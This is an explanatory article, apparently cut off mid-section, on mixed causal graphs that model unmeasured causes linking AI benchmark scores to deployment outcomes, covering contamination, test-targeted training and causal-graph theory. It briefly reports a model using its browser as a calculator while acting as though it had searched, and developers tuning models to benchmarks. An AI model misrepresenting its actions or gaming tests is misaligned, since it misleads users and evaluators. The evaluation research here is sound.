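# Acyclic directed mixed graphs as a model of hidden causes that stop AI evaluation results from transferring to deployment

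## Test scores, deployment outcomes and hidden common causes

An acyclic directed mixed graph (ADMG) is a diagram of cause and effect for data in which some causes were not measured. One-way arrows point from causes to their effects, and a two-headed arrow joins two measured variables that share an unmeasured cause. Epidemiologists, economists and computer scientists use causal graphs to work out which conclusions their data can support.

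An AI evaluation tests a system under chosen conditions to forecast how it will behave in use. The deployment outcome is what the system then does, or how well it does it, when real users rely on it. A test result transfers if it correctly forecasts the deployment outcome. Many results do not transfer, and one possible reason is that the score and the outcome both depend on something that nobody recorded. No published study appears to apply acyclic directed mixed graphs (ADMGs) by name to this problem. The closest work concerns usage logs, clinical prediction models and causal models of benchmark scores.

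### A coding test and the people who would have to accept the code

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems that OpenAI selected in 2024 from resolved bug reports and requests in 12 open-source Python projects. A model receives the report or request, along with the project's code from before the fix, and writes a patch. An automated grader then runs tests that the model has not seen, and the problem counts as solved only if the patch passes all of them. Developers came to quote the score routinely when they announced new models. A natural reading of a 60% score is that the model could resolve 60% of such issues for a real project.

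METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tested that reading with maintainers, the people who decide which code enters a project. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 AI-written patches without knowing whether a person or a machine had written them. Because reviewers are inconsistent, METR also included 47 human-written patches that the projects had accepted years before. The maintainers accepted 68% of those, and METR expressed every other acceptance rate as a share of that 68%. Even after this adjustment, they would have rejected roughly half of the AI patches that had passed the grader, and their acceptance rate was about 24 percentage points below the benchmark score. They rejected some patches for style and others for breaking other code or failing to fix the reported bug. METR does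 not treat this as a limit on the agents' ability, because each agent had a single attempt and no chance to respond to comments, and the newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, dates from 2025.

A constant gap between score and outcome would do little harm, because anyone who knew its size could subtract it from the score and still have a decent forecast. Forecasts suffer when the relation between score and outcome differs between models, and METR's evidence that it does is weak. Acceptance by maintainers rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than the benchmark score, but the difference is significant only at the 10% level. Among models that were the best available at their release, the difference shrinks to 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1.

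However, there is a separate reason to expect the relation to drift. Models may have seen benchmark material in training, which raises their scores without necessarily raising their skill. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how OpenAI had one model question three others, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about the benchmark's problems. For at least some tasks, all three could reproduce the original human fix or verbatim details of the problem text, so they had seen this material in training. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter that the task description did not explicitly ask for, and the model's written reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from the project's release notes.

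The same audit also found errors that lower scores. Of 138 problems that an earlier OpenAI model did not solve reliably, 59.4% had serious defects in their tests or descriptions, and many of the tests rejected correct solutions. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* explains that programmers write such tests to check one particular change, so the tests can be too strict for judging other solutions. A model's score therefore depends on its skill, its exposure to the answers and the quirks of the grader.

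The gap between test results and deployment outcomes is not limited to coding. In *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured*, Mondal and Bhardwaj (2026) collected more than two dozen documented deployments in education, healthcare, software and law where systems tested well but gave disappointing results in use. One was a widely used hospital model for predicting sepsis, which did well in internal validation but later missed 67% of cases. A collection of known cases cannot show how common the gap is.

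### Arrows, common causes and colliders

A directed acyclic graph (DAG) is a diagram of variables joined by one-way causal arrows, in which no path along the arrows leads from a variable back to itself. An arrow from X to Y means that Y responds to changes in X when every other variable in the graph stays fixed. Leaving out the arrow is the stronger claim, because it rules out any such direct response. A variable's mechanism is the rule that determines its value from its causes, usually with some element of chance.

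Two variables are independent if learning the value of one leaves the probabilities of the other unchanged. They are conditionally independent given a third variable Z if the same holds among cases that share a value of Z. In symbols, X and Y are conditionally independent given Z when

P(x, y | z) = P(x | z) · P(y | z)

for every value z that can occur. The shape of a graph settles many such independences before anyone has put a number on it. In a chain, X → Z → Y, the two ends generally go together, and the association disappears among cases with the same Z. A common cause, X ← Z → Y, behaves identically as far as the data go, although X has no effect on Y whatever.

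Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026), in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, give an example from hiring. An employee's educational pedigree may predict managers' ratings because earlier advantages lead both to a prestigious school and to favourable assignments at work. The prediction is not evidence of diligence. If the advantages are missing from the records, they are a latent variable, which is one that affects the data without appearing in them. A latent variable that causes two or more recorded variables is a latent confounder. Mukundan and colleagues add that an association due to a common cause can still support good forecasts within a given setting. Other evidence is needed to show whether acting on those forecasts will improve matters.

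In a collider, X → Z ← Y, by contrast, two arrowheads meet at Z, and X and Y are independent overall but become dependent among cases with a particular value of Z. Suppose a firm hires anyone with a strong degree or a strong interview, and the two are unrelated among applicants. They are related among the firm's employees, since an employee with a weak degree must have interviewed well. Employers see job performance mainly for the people they hired, so this can mislead anyone who validates a hiring test on existing staff. Longer paths combine these shapes, and m-separation is the rule for finding which variables are independent in a mixed graph.

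### An example with five variables

No company's data lie behind the following example; its variables and numbers are purely illustrative. A company develops a large number of models and keeps four facts about each:

- B, whether the model had extra training aimed at the benchmark
- S, whether its benchmark score was high or low
- A, whether the company gave it a narrow or a wide release
- D, whether it succeeded in deployment

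A fifth variable, C, is the model's capability at the work users will bring to it. C affects the data but is not recorded. The graph has six arrows. Extra training and capability both raise the score (B → S, C → S). The company sets the breadth of release from the score and from what it knows about the training (S → A, B → A). Success depends on capability and breadth of release (C → D, A → D).

| Capability C (unrecorded) | Share of models, whatever B is | P(S high) without extra training | P(S high) with extra training | P(D success), narrow release | P(D success), wide release |
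|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Low | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

Extra training helps the weak models most. It triples their chance of a high score, while the strong models' chance was already near the top. Wide release lowers success for all models, as might happen if a larger public made more varied requests, and it hurts the weak models more. The table doesn't show how many models get the extra training or what rule the company follows for A. The company chooses both, so they must be stated in any calculation that depends on them.

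Real events resemble several of these arrows. The leaked SWE-bench answers resemble B → S, and so does the version of Llama 4 Maverick that Meta entered on LMArena, a site that ranks models by people's votes between pairs of answers. LMArena said in The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) that Meta had customised that version to suit human preferences. Three days later, The Decoder (2025) reported that the standard version ranked 32nd.

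Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes an example of the step from S to A. The company wrote an instruction that kept its coding assistant's replies short. Its evaluations showed no loss of quality, so it shipped the instruction with a new model on 16 April 2026. It then ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop, and withdrew the instruction four days after release. A developer can also decide not to release a model at all, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026).

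The missing arrows express most of the graph's assumptions. With no arrow from B to C, training for the benchmark doesn't change capability at all, though real training usually does. With no arrow from S to D, a score affects users only through the release decision. B and C also share no cause, so the company does not choose its weaker models for benchmark training. Any of these assumptions could be false for a real company.

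Under these assumptions, capability (C) is a common cause of the score (S) and the deployment outcome (D), which is the main reason the score is informative about deployment. S is a collider between extra training (B) and C. Capability and extra training are unrelated across all the models, but they are related among the high scorers, because a high score without extra training is better evidence of capability than the same score with it. The graph also implies that S and D are conditionally independent given C and breadth of release (A), so among models with equal capability and breadth of release, the score doesn't help predict the deployment outcome. The company cannot check this because its records don't include C. A mixed graph replaces C with a two-headed edge, S ↔ D.

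### Observing a release and ordering one

Records of past releases show how models fared when the company chose their breadth of release in its usual way. A manager who is about to change that breadth needs to know how models would fare after the change. Judea Pearl writes such an intervention as do(A), which means setting A from outside and cutting every influence that normally determines it. On the graph, do(A) removes the arrows into A and leaves all the others in place. P(D | A = wide) is the success rate among models that got a wide release, and P(D | do(A = wide)) is the rate that would follow if every model got one.

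Random assignment is the most dependable way to carry out a do() in practice. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 UK adults written medical scenarios and asked them what might be wrong and where to seek help. They randomly assigned participants to use one of three language models or whatever sources they would normally use at home. People who choose to ask a chatbot about their symptoms may know less about medicine, or worry more, than people who don't, so simply comparing the two groups would mix those differences with the effect of the chatbot. Random assignment stops such traits from influencing who uses a model. Participants without an assigned model had 1.76 times higher odds of naming a relevant condition than those with one, and Bean and colleagues can treat this difference as an effect of the models because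 assignment was random. They collected the data in 2024 with GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, so the figure may not hold for current systems.

In the invented example the two quantities can even point in opposite directions. Suppose that no model gets extra training and that the company releases a model widely exactly when its score is high. Half of the models then score high, and four fifths of those have high capability. The success rates in the company's records will be

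P(D success | A = wide) = 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.70

P(D success | A = narrow) = 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.66

and wide release looks slightly beneficial. If the company instead ignores the scores and gives every model the same release, half of the models in either case have high capability:

P(D success | do(A = wide)) = 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.55

P(D success | do(A = narrow)) = 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.75

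Wide release lowers the success rate by 20 percentage points, but in the records it is associated with a gain of 4 points. Capability causes this discrepancy because it raises the score, which leads to wide release, and also raises success directly. The second pair of sums uses the shares of C, which the company has never recorded.

### Models, prompts and users

Each probability in the table is a proportion of some population of cases. The cases may be models, prompts given to a single model, or people who use it, and in work on AI it is easy to switch from one population to another without noticing. A variable that varies in one population can be constant in another, and a constant cannot make two other variables correlated.

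METR compared benchmark scores with maintainers' decisions across five models. Capability and exposure to the benchmark both differ between models, so both can affect the relation between score and acceptance. METR's confidence intervals do not account for the small number of models, because they treat the patches as a random sample and the models as fixed. The intervals indicate how much the results might change with other patches from the same five models, but not with other models.

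In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) took conversations that users had held with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user message, and had an unreleased model write the next reply. They used the share of replies with a given kind of misbehaviour as the forecast for that model after release. Within such a sample of prompts, the model's training and capability are the same in every case, so neither can be a confounder. The cases differ in topic, the difficulty of the request, or the state of the tools that the model can call. Replacing the old model with the new one while keeping the conversation fixed is an intervention, and Williams and colleagues describe it that way.

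Their forecasts tracked the real rates well overall, with a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale across 60 pairs of behaviour and release. One forecast failed badly. GPT-5.4 sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while acting as though it had run a search, and this happened in 35.2 cases per 100,000 rather than the forecast 1.7. Like most of the largest errors, this one came mainly from differences between the simulated environment and the real one, and less from changes in what users asked. Such a cause is hard to detect from simulation data or deployment data alone, because the environment may hardly vary within either and differ only between them.

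When each case is a user, the important hidden variables are traits of the users. When Bean and colleagues gave the models the full text of each scenario, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time. Participants who worked with the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases. In the transcripts, the models mentioned a relevant condition in only about 66 to 73% of conversations, and participants then often left it out of their answers. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the opening message had only part of the necessary information. How well people understand the symptoms plausibly affects both what they tell the model and how they interpret its reply, which would make this understanding a latent confounder among users. This understanding could not affect the test of the models alone, because every prompt contained the whole scenario.

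The five-variable example describes a population of models, and its 0.5 probability of high capability means that half of the company's models are highly capable. Each model has a single value of C, so for any one model the 0.5 can only express how unsure the company is before it has seen a score.

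## How a mixed graph represents causes nobody measured

An analyst can keep the unrecorded capability (C) in the graph and make assumptions about it, or remove it and mark the variables it connected. Removing it produces an ADMG.

*Nested Markov Properties for Acyclic Directed Mixed Graphs* (Richardson, Evans and colleagues, 2017) gives one reason for removing latent variables: in general, infinitely many DAGs with latent variables imply the same independences among the recorded variables. Capability could be one trait or several, and it could depend on an unrecorded training budget, without changing those independences. *Everything that can be learned about a causal structure with latent variables* (2024) shows that some of these graphs can't be distinguished even by intervening on the recorded variables. For instance, any graph in which a latent variable has causes has an indistinguishable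 counterpart in which that variable has none.

The other reason is that assumptions about a latent variable's possible values or distribution can greatly affect the model. Suppose that the score and the outcome each have three grades instead of two, and consider only models with the same training and the same breadth of release. If capability has just two levels, the probability of each combination of score s and outcome d in this group is

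P(s, d) = P(C high) · P(s | C high) · P(d | C high) + P(C low) · P(s | C low) · P(d | C low)

Each of the two terms, written out for all nine combinations, is a 3 × 3 table with proportional rows. The sum of two such tables always has a determinant of zero. With three levels of capability, any table is possible. Records with a clearly nonzero determinant would therefore be evidence against two-level capability, but not against a hidden common cause. An analyst who had assumed two levels for convenience might mistake them for evidence against the hidden cause.

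Latent-variable DAGs also pose practical difficulties. *A Transformational Characterization of Markov Equivalence for Directed Acyclic Graphs* (Zhang and Spirtes, 2005) points out that an algorithm looking for the best one has infinitely many candidates, each usually hard to fit to data. But *Margins of discrete Bayesian networks* (2015) cautions that extra assumptions about latent variables are sometimes crucial to a model's usefulness. Estimating each AI model's capability requires such assumptions, because a graph without C has no variable for capability.

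### Origins

Zhao (2025), in *On statistical and causal models associated with acyclic directed mixed graphs*, traces graphs with two kinds of edge to the geneticist Sewall Wright, who introduced causal diagrams in a 1920 paper on coat patterns in guinea pigs. Wright used one kind of edge for causal influence and the other for correlation that the causes in the diagram did not explain, which he called "residual correlation" in 1934. Social scientists still use linear models like his.

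*Equivalence and Synthesis of Causal Models* (Verma and Pearl, 1990) arrives at two-headed edges from a different problem, which is to find a graph of the recorded variables alone that has the same independences as a larger DAG with hidden variables. Sometimes no DAG of the recorded variables has them. Consider X → Y ← U → Z ← W, where U is hidden. Y and Z are dependent, so they need an edge. But Y → Z would make X and Z dependent, and Z → Y would make W and Y dependent, although both pairs are independent in the larger graph. A two-headed edge, as in X → Y ↔ Z ← W, keeps both pairs independent because it makes Y and Z colliders.

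Richardson and Spirtes developed a stricter class of mixed graphs in *Ancestral Graph Markov Models* (2002). A year later, according to Zhao, Richardson published the first formal account of the statistical model defined by all the independences an ADMG implies.

### Latent projection

As in a DAG, the one-way arrows of an ADMG cannot form a loop. Two variables can have both an arrow and a two-headed edge between them. X → Y together with X ↔ Y means X affects Y and the two share a hidden cause.

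Latent projection is the procedure that turns a DAG with latent variables into an ADMG. In the version that Richardson and colleagues use, one keeps only the recorded variables and applies two rules to every pair of them, v and w:

1. Draw v → w if the DAG has a path of one-way arrows from v to w on which every variable in between is latent. A direct arrow qualifies, since it has nothing in between.
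2. Draw v ↔ w if the DAG has a path between v and w on which every variable in between is latent and none is a collider, and which has an arrowhead at v and another at w.

The running example has four recorded variables: extra training (B), score (S), breadth of release (A) and deployment outcome (D). Four of their six pairs have a direct arrow in the DAG, so rule 1 keeps B → S, B → A, S → A and A → D. Rule 2 adds nothing to these pairs because the only latent variable, C, affects only S and D.

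For S and D, the path S ← C → D has a single variable in between. It is latent, it isn't a collider, and the path has arrowheads at both ends, so rule 2 gives S ↔ D. Rule 1 does not give S → D, because the only path of arrows from S to D goes through A, which the company records. The last pair is B and D. Every path between them goes through S or A, so they get no edge. The complete ADMG is

B → S, B → A, S → A, A → D, S ↔ D

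Each edge missing from the ADMG depends on an assumption about the DAG. If extra training also changed capability, the DAG would have an arrow B → C, and the path B → C → D would add B → D to the ADMG. If a manager privately tried out each model and let the impression influence the release, capability would affect A by a route that the company does not record, and rule 2 would add S ↔ A and A ↔ D. C would then be a cause of three recorded variables, which ordinary mixed graphs cannot always represent fully. *Graphs for margins of Bayesian networks* (Evans, 2014) introduced edges that join three or more variables at once to represent such cases.

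Many different DAGs have the same projection. The projection would still contain S ↔ D if C were two separate traits that each affected both the score and the outcome, or if C affected users only through some unrecorded skill. An analyst using the ADMG doesn't have to choose between these possibilities.

### m-separation

M-separation depends on the paths between two variables. A path is a chain of edges that passes through no variable twice, and it may run against the arrows. The arrowheads of two-headed edges count in determining whether a variable inside the path is a collider. One variable is an ancestor of another if a path of one-way arrows leads from the first to the second.

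Let Z be a set of recorded variables, possibly empty, that does not include X or Y. A path between X and Y is m-connecting given Z if

- no non-collider on the path is in Z, and
- every collider on the path is in Z or is an ancestor of a variable in Z.

Z m-separates X and Y if no path between them is m-connecting given Z. In that case, X and Y are conditionally independent given Z in every distribution that fits the graph. The second condition refers to ancestors because the effects of a collider carry information about it. In the example, learning how widely the company released a model gives some information about its score.

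In a graph with only one-way arrows, m-separation is the same as the older rule of d-separation. Richardson and colleagues prove that latent projection preserves these separations, so a set of recorded variables d-separates two others in the original DAG if and only if it m-separates them in the ADMG. Removing C therefore changes no conclusion about independence among B, S, A and D.

Suppose first that the company gives every model a narrow release, whatever its score or training. This is the intervention do(A = narrow), so the arrows into A disappear. A is now a constant and cannot transmit any association. What remains is

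B → S ↔ D

The only path from B to D has a collider, S. When Z is empty, the path is not m-connecting, so extra training and deployment success are independent. If Z contains S, the path is m-connecting and the two can be dependent. In the example, 75% of models succeed under narrow release, with or without extra training. But among high scorers, the success rate is 84% without extra training and 78% with it.

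Among low scorers, the rate is 66% in both groups because these numbers happen to cancel out. An m-connecting path does not guarantee dependence in every subgroup, or even overall, although m-separation does guarantee independence. Researchers who infer a graph from data usually assume faithfulness, which means that the data have no independences beyond those the graph implies.

When the company goes back to choosing releases based on scores and training, the graph has four paths from B to D: B → A → D, B → S → A → D, B → S ↔ D and B → A ← S ↔ D. At least one of these paths is m-connecting whether Z contains S, A, both or neither.

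| Variables in Z | An m-connecting path from B to D | Why it is m-connecting |
|---|---|---|
| None | B → A → D | A is a non-collider and is not in Z |
| S | B → A → D | A is a non-collider and is not in Z |
| A | B → S ↔ D | S is a collider and an ancestor of A |
| S and A | B → S ↔ D | S is a collider and is in Z |

No set Z separates B from D, even though the graph has no edge between them. Leaving A out of Z keeps open the path by which training affects the release. Including A closes that path but opens the one through the hidden cause.

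Verma and Pearl proved that no set of recorded variables separates two recorded variables if and only if an inducing path connects them. On an inducing path, every recorded variable between the ends is a collider, and every collider is an ancestor of one of the ends. B → S ← C → D is an inducing path in the original DAG because S is a collider and an ancestor of D through A. Under do(A = narrow), the arrow from S to A is removed, so S is no longer an ancestor of D and the path is no longer inducing. Verma and Pearl also warned that a hidden common cause can do more than link its own two effects. Here C directly affects only S and D, but it helps make B and D inseparable.

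B and D are the only pair without an edge, and the graph implies no conditional independence among the four recorded variables. Richardson and colleagues use a graph with the same structure to show how little an analyst could learn from independence tests in this case. The FCI algorithm, which uses such tests to look for causal structure, would join every pair of variables and could not put a definite arrowhead on any edge. The graph still restricts the records through the Verma constraint, which is useful for working out deployment effects.

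A company could check the missing edge between B and D directly by assigning breadth of release at random. Training would then no longer affect release, and the graph implies that models with extra training would succeed as often as the others at each breadth of release. A clear difference would show that some assumption was wrong. Perhaps the extra training had changed capability, or the company had chosen its weaker models for extra training.

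### Ancestral graphs

Richardson and Spirtes designed maximal ancestral graphs so that this kind of situation cannot occur. These graphs have at most one edge between any two variables, and every missing edge corresponds to an independence. To achieve this, an ancestral graph may not contain X ↔ Y if either variable is an ancestor of the other. The ADMG in the example breaks this rule because it contains both S ↔ D and S → A → D.

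Zhang and Spirtes describe how to build the maximal ancestral graph for a DAG with latent variables. Two recorded variables get an edge if no set of the other recorded variables separates them. The edge has an arrowhead at each end whose variable is not an ancestor of the other, and a plain end otherwise. In the example every pair is inseparable, and B comes before S, S before A, and A before D in the causal order. The result is

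B → S, B → A, B → D, S → A, S → D, A → D

This graph correctly shows which variables affect which others and, like the ADMG, implies no independences. But it no longer shows that S and D have a hidden common cause. The arrow S → D means only that the score affects the outcome, directly or indirectly, and that no set of recorded variables separates the two. In the example, an evaluator who mistook the arrow for a direct effect would wrongly expect a higher score to change deployment success even with the release held fixed. If the company gives every model the same release, S is no longer an ancestor of D, and the maximal ancestral graph of B, S and D is B → S ↔ D, the same as in the ADMG.

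Ancestral graphs have an advantage over latent projection when cases are missing from the records. Latent projection deals with unrecorded variables, but it has no rule for selection, the loss of whole cases for reasons related to the variables of interest. *A Characterization of Markov Equivalence Classes for Directed Acyclic Graphs* (Zhang, 2007) repeats an example by Chris Meek about a randomised trial of a drug that does nothing except cause unpleasant side effects. Sicker patients suffer worse side effects, and patients with severe side effects tend to drop out. Those who remain in the treatment group are therefore healthier than the control group, and they recover faster. Treatment and recovery have no common cause and neither affects the other, but they are correlated among the patients who stay.

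Deployment records can have the same defect. A company that hears only from customers who kept using its product has lost the ones the product served worst. Ancestral graphs can represent this selection with a third kind of edge, which has no arrowheads. Richardson and Spirtes proved that if one starts with an ancestral graph and ignores some variables, or restricts attention to cases with particular values of others, another ancestral graph represents the resulting independences.

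The ADMG is more useful to an evaluator who wants to know what would happen under a different release policy, because it keeps the effect of S on A separate from the hidden connection between S and D. An ancestral graph may be better for learning a graph from data, or for data with heavy selection.

### What a two-headed edge means

So far S ↔ D has stood for a latent variable that affects both S and D, a common reading that recent papers still use. *Beyond Directed Acyclic Graphs* (2026) defines a two-headed edge between X and Y as a hidden variable U with arrows to both. *Algebraic implicitization techniques in the graphical models program* (2026) describes the edge slightly more cautiously, as confounding "typically by some unobserved common cause".

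Zhao, in a version of the 2025 paper revised in November 2026, argues for a different default. On this reading an ADMG represents a system of equations, one for each recorded variable, and each equation has an error term for everything that the graph leaves out. For the running example the equations are

B = f₁(E₁)

S = f₂(B, E₂)

A = f₃(B, S, E₃)

D = f₄(A, E₄)

The functions can take any form. The two-headed edge S ↔ D means that the error terms E₂ and E₄ may be dependent. A missing two-headed edge means independence, so E₁, E₃ and the pair (E₂, E₄) must be independent of one another. The equations don't specify why E₂ and E₄ might be dependent.

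One can also derive equations like these from the common reading. *Causal invariance in graphical models with latent variables* (2026) starts from latent variables, projects them out and obtains equations with dependent errors. The disagreement is over whether such errors must always come from latent variables. Zhao objects to treating an ADMG as shorthand for some large, unspecified DAG that generated the data, because this commits the analyst to Reichenbach's common cause principle, which Zhao's equations do not require. Under this principle, two correlated variables that do not affect each other have a common cause, and they are independent among cases that share its value.

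Part of Zhao's case is mathematical. Zhao argues that a good definition should permit exactly the distributions found by adding latent variables to a graph in every permitted way, working out the possible distributions, and then ignoring the added variables. Both readings meet this standard, but they permit different larger graphs. The common reading permits only DAGs, so a common cause must replace every two-headed edge. The equation reading also permits larger graphs that keep two-headed edges, provided that these edges join only variables with no arrows into them. Zhao considers the equation reading more natural because it leaves nothing about the two-headed edges to explain, but acknowledges that this is a matter of opinion.

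The two readings can permit different data. Suppose four fair coins form a chain, W ↔ X ↔ Y ↔ Z, and X and Y always match, except that they always differ when W and Z are both heads. The missing edges require W to be independent of Y and Z taken together, and Z to be independent of W and X taken together. The coins can meet both requirements, so the equation reading permits the pattern. On the common reading, each edge stands for a separate hidden cause, and the pattern can hold in at most three quarters of cases. Once the hidden cause that X and Y share is fixed, along with any remaining chance, X can depend only on W, and Y only on Z. Suppose X and Y match in the three combinations where the pattern requires it. Then X's value when W is tails equals both of Y's possible values, and X's value when W is heads equals Y's value when Z is tails. All four values are therefore the same, so X and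 Y also match when W and Z are both heads, where the pattern requires them to differ. Zhao notes that differences of this kind are closely related to Bell's inequalities in quantum mechanics, which limit the correlations that hidden common causes can produce.

Evaluation records are unlikely to contain such a pattern, and in the running example the readings permit the same distributions. Zhao states that the readings coincide whenever any two variables connected by a path of two-headed edges are also joined directly by one. Only S and D have a two-headed edge in the example, so the condition holds. In the first version of the paper, from January 2025, Zhao wrote that no "massive difference" was to be expected when the graph is the same. The choice of reading affects which assumptions an evaluator has to defend, but it doesn't change any calculation from the company's records.

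Under the common reading, an evaluator who draws S ↔ D asserts that some variable such as capability exists and has a value for every model, and that the score and the outcome are independent among models that share this value and the same breadth of release. These are substantial claims, and the drug trial shows that a correlation in selected records can arise without any common cause. Making them lets the evaluator look for further tests that measure capability, or ask what would happen to both the score and the outcome if a developer raised it. Zhao is doubtful about questions like the last one as long as the latent variable is unspecified, because it is hard to say what changing it would involve.

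Under the equation reading, an evaluator asserts only that the unexplained parts of the score and the outcome may be correlated. The claims that need defending are about the missing edges:

- Extra training affects the outcome only through the release decision.
- The score, too, affects the outcome only through the release decision.
- Whatever leads the company to give a model extra training is unrelated to the other influences on its score and its success.
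- Apart from the score and the training, nothing that influences the release is related to those other influences either.

The common reading also depends on all four of these claims. Zhao complains that, in practice, people who think of an ADMG as a hidden DAG spend their effort explaining the two-headed edges they have drawn and neglect the ones they have left out, although the missing edges make it possible to compute causal effects. Zhao argues for this but gives no data on how analysts behave. Still, the manager's private trial is easy to overlook, and it would make the last claim false without changing anything about S ↔ D.

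The equation reading is therefore the safer default for an evaluator who has only scores, release decisions and outcomes. It leaves out too much when the question is about the hidden cause itself, such as whether a new training method will raise capability. When there are scientific reasons to believe in a particular common cause, Zhao advises analysts to include it in the graph explicitly, even if nobody has measured it, and to reserve two-headed edges for correlations whose source is unknown.

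## Why a score can predict deployment and stop predicting after training on the test

In the invented company's records, a hidden common cause made wide release look helpful when it was harmful. But forecasts of deployment from a score also depend on hidden common causes. If every model gets the same release, the score (S) is informative about the deployment outcome (D) only because of the edge S ↔ D, which represents a hidden common cause. A forecast can fail when something changes the score without changing capability (C), as training aimed at the benchmark (B) can.

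### What a high score is worth

Suppose the company gives every model a wide release and no model gets extra training. Capable models are half of all models but most of the high scorers:

P(C high | S high) = (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8

The same calculation gives 0.2 for low scorers. The success rates are then

P(D success | S high) = 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.70

P(D success | S low) = 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.40

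If every model gets extra training instead, high scores become more common, especially among weak models:

P(C high | S high) = (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.6

P(D success | S high) = 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.60

| Extra training | Models with a high score | Success after a high score | Success after a low score | Success overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 70% | 40% | 55% |
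| Every model | 75% | 60% | 40% | 55% |

Overall success stays at 55% because the training does not change capability. A high score becomes less useful for telling capable models from weak ones. Capable models are four times as likely as weak ones to score high without the training, but only 1.5 times as likely with it. If the training had raised both chances in the same proportion, a high score would be as informative as before. A low score remains as informative here because capable models are a quarter as likely as weak ones to score low, with or without the training.

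A company that learned the 70% and 40% figures from older models, and then started training every new model for the benchmark, would expect 0.75 × 0.70 + 0.25 × 0.40 = 62.5% of the new models to succeed, but only 55% do. If the company keeps a record of the training, it can use 60% for high scorers and be right on average. The score is still less informative than before, because the success rates of high and low scorers now differ by 20 percentage points instead of 30.

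*Unbiased Evaluation of Large Language Models from a Causal Perspective* (Chen, Tian and colleagues, 2025) defines evaluation bias as the expected estimate of a model's capability minus its true capability. Leaked test questions often make this bias positive. In the example, the extra training raises a weak model's chance of a high score by 40 percentage points and a strong model's by 10, so no single correction fits both.

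### Predictive scores and causal scores

A score is predictive if success rates differ between models with different scores. It is causal if intervening to change the score would change the success rate. The score in the example is predictive but not causal when release is held fixed.

Imagine a faulty grader that gives every model a high score. This is the intervention do(S = high), and it removes every edge with an arrowhead at S, including S ↔ D. The high scorers are now simply all the models, so

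P(D success | do(S = high), do(A = wide)) = P(D success | do(A = wide)) = 0.55

A grader that failed every model would give the same 55%. The extra training resembles a partial version of this intervention, so its 60% lies between 70% and 55%. Repeated rounds of training towards the test could bring the figure closer to 55%.

The score does have an effect if the company uses it to decide how widely to release a model. Suppose again that the company releases a model widely exactly when its score is high. With the faulty grader, it would release every model widely and 55% would succeed, whereas with a grader that failed every model, it would release them all narrowly and 75% would succeed. Raising the scores artificially would therefore do harm, but only through the release decision.

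### A prediction that a developer could test

The score S is a collider on the path B → S ↔ D, so extra training (B) and success (D) can be related among models with equal scores. Under wide release, high-scoring models with extra training succeed 10 percentage points less often than high-scoring models without it.

This suggests that, among real models with the same score and the same breadth of release, those with more training aimed at the benchmark should do worse in deployment. The graph alone doesn't imply this, because it allows a relation in either direction. The prediction also requires that the training raise weak models' chances of getting that score by a larger factor than strong models'. That is plausible for high scores, since strong models have less room to improve.

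A good test would assign the extra training at random. Otherwise the company might choose its weaker models for that training, and they would do worse than other models with equal scores simply because they were weaker. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 70% and 60% at the usual 5% significance level, the test would need about 350 high-scoring models in each group, by a standard formula. No developer releases that many. A developer could make do with fewer by replacing the single verdict on each model with a finer measure, such as the share of users' tasks that it completes.

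### When the training also makes the model better

Training for a test often teaches something useful, and the mixed graph then needs the additional arrow B → D.

Suppose the extra training raises the share of capable models from 50% to 60% and the rest of the table stays the same. Under wide release, 60% of the trained models succeed, compared with 55% of the others. But among high scorers, the trained models succeed about 65% of the time and the others 70%. The training improved the models, but their scores exaggerate the improvement. Trained high scorers would do better than untrained ones only if the training raised the share of capable models above about 73%. A developer therefore needs both comparisons. If the developer assigns the training at random and releases all the models in the same way, the difference in success across all models measures what the training did for users, and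 the difference at equal scores shows whether a given score now indicates a lower chance of success.

To look for real improvement, researchers can aim the training at some benchmarks and test on others. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) does this in its "evaluation-blind" setting, where the researchers choose training data to resemble one set of benchmarks and evaluate the model on a separate set. Gains on the second set can't come from training aimed at those tests, but they may come from learning a style that benchmarks share and users' requests lack.

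In *soft contamination*, training data contains a test question's content in different words. A model that learns from such text may also improve on other questions of the same task. This improvement is called "shallow generalization" in research on soft contamination, and it falls between memory and skill. Whether it helps users depends on how closely their requests resemble the test.

### LeakScale

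Contamination means test questions or answers have entered a model's training data. Finding them there doesn't show how much they changed the score, because leaked questions may also be easier or more familiar than others. *LeakScale* (Singh, 2026) avoids this problem by controlling which answers each model sees, so that exposure to the benchmark is an intervention.

Singh built 2,048 new tasks, half of them database queries in SQLite and half short Python programs. Each task has an arbitrary key and four candidate values, and a private registry determines which value is correct for that key. Nothing in the task reveals the right value, so a model that has not seen the registry can only guess. Software inserts the model's choice into the query or program and runs it on hidden data. Singh kept a task only if exactly one of the four values passed every hidden check.

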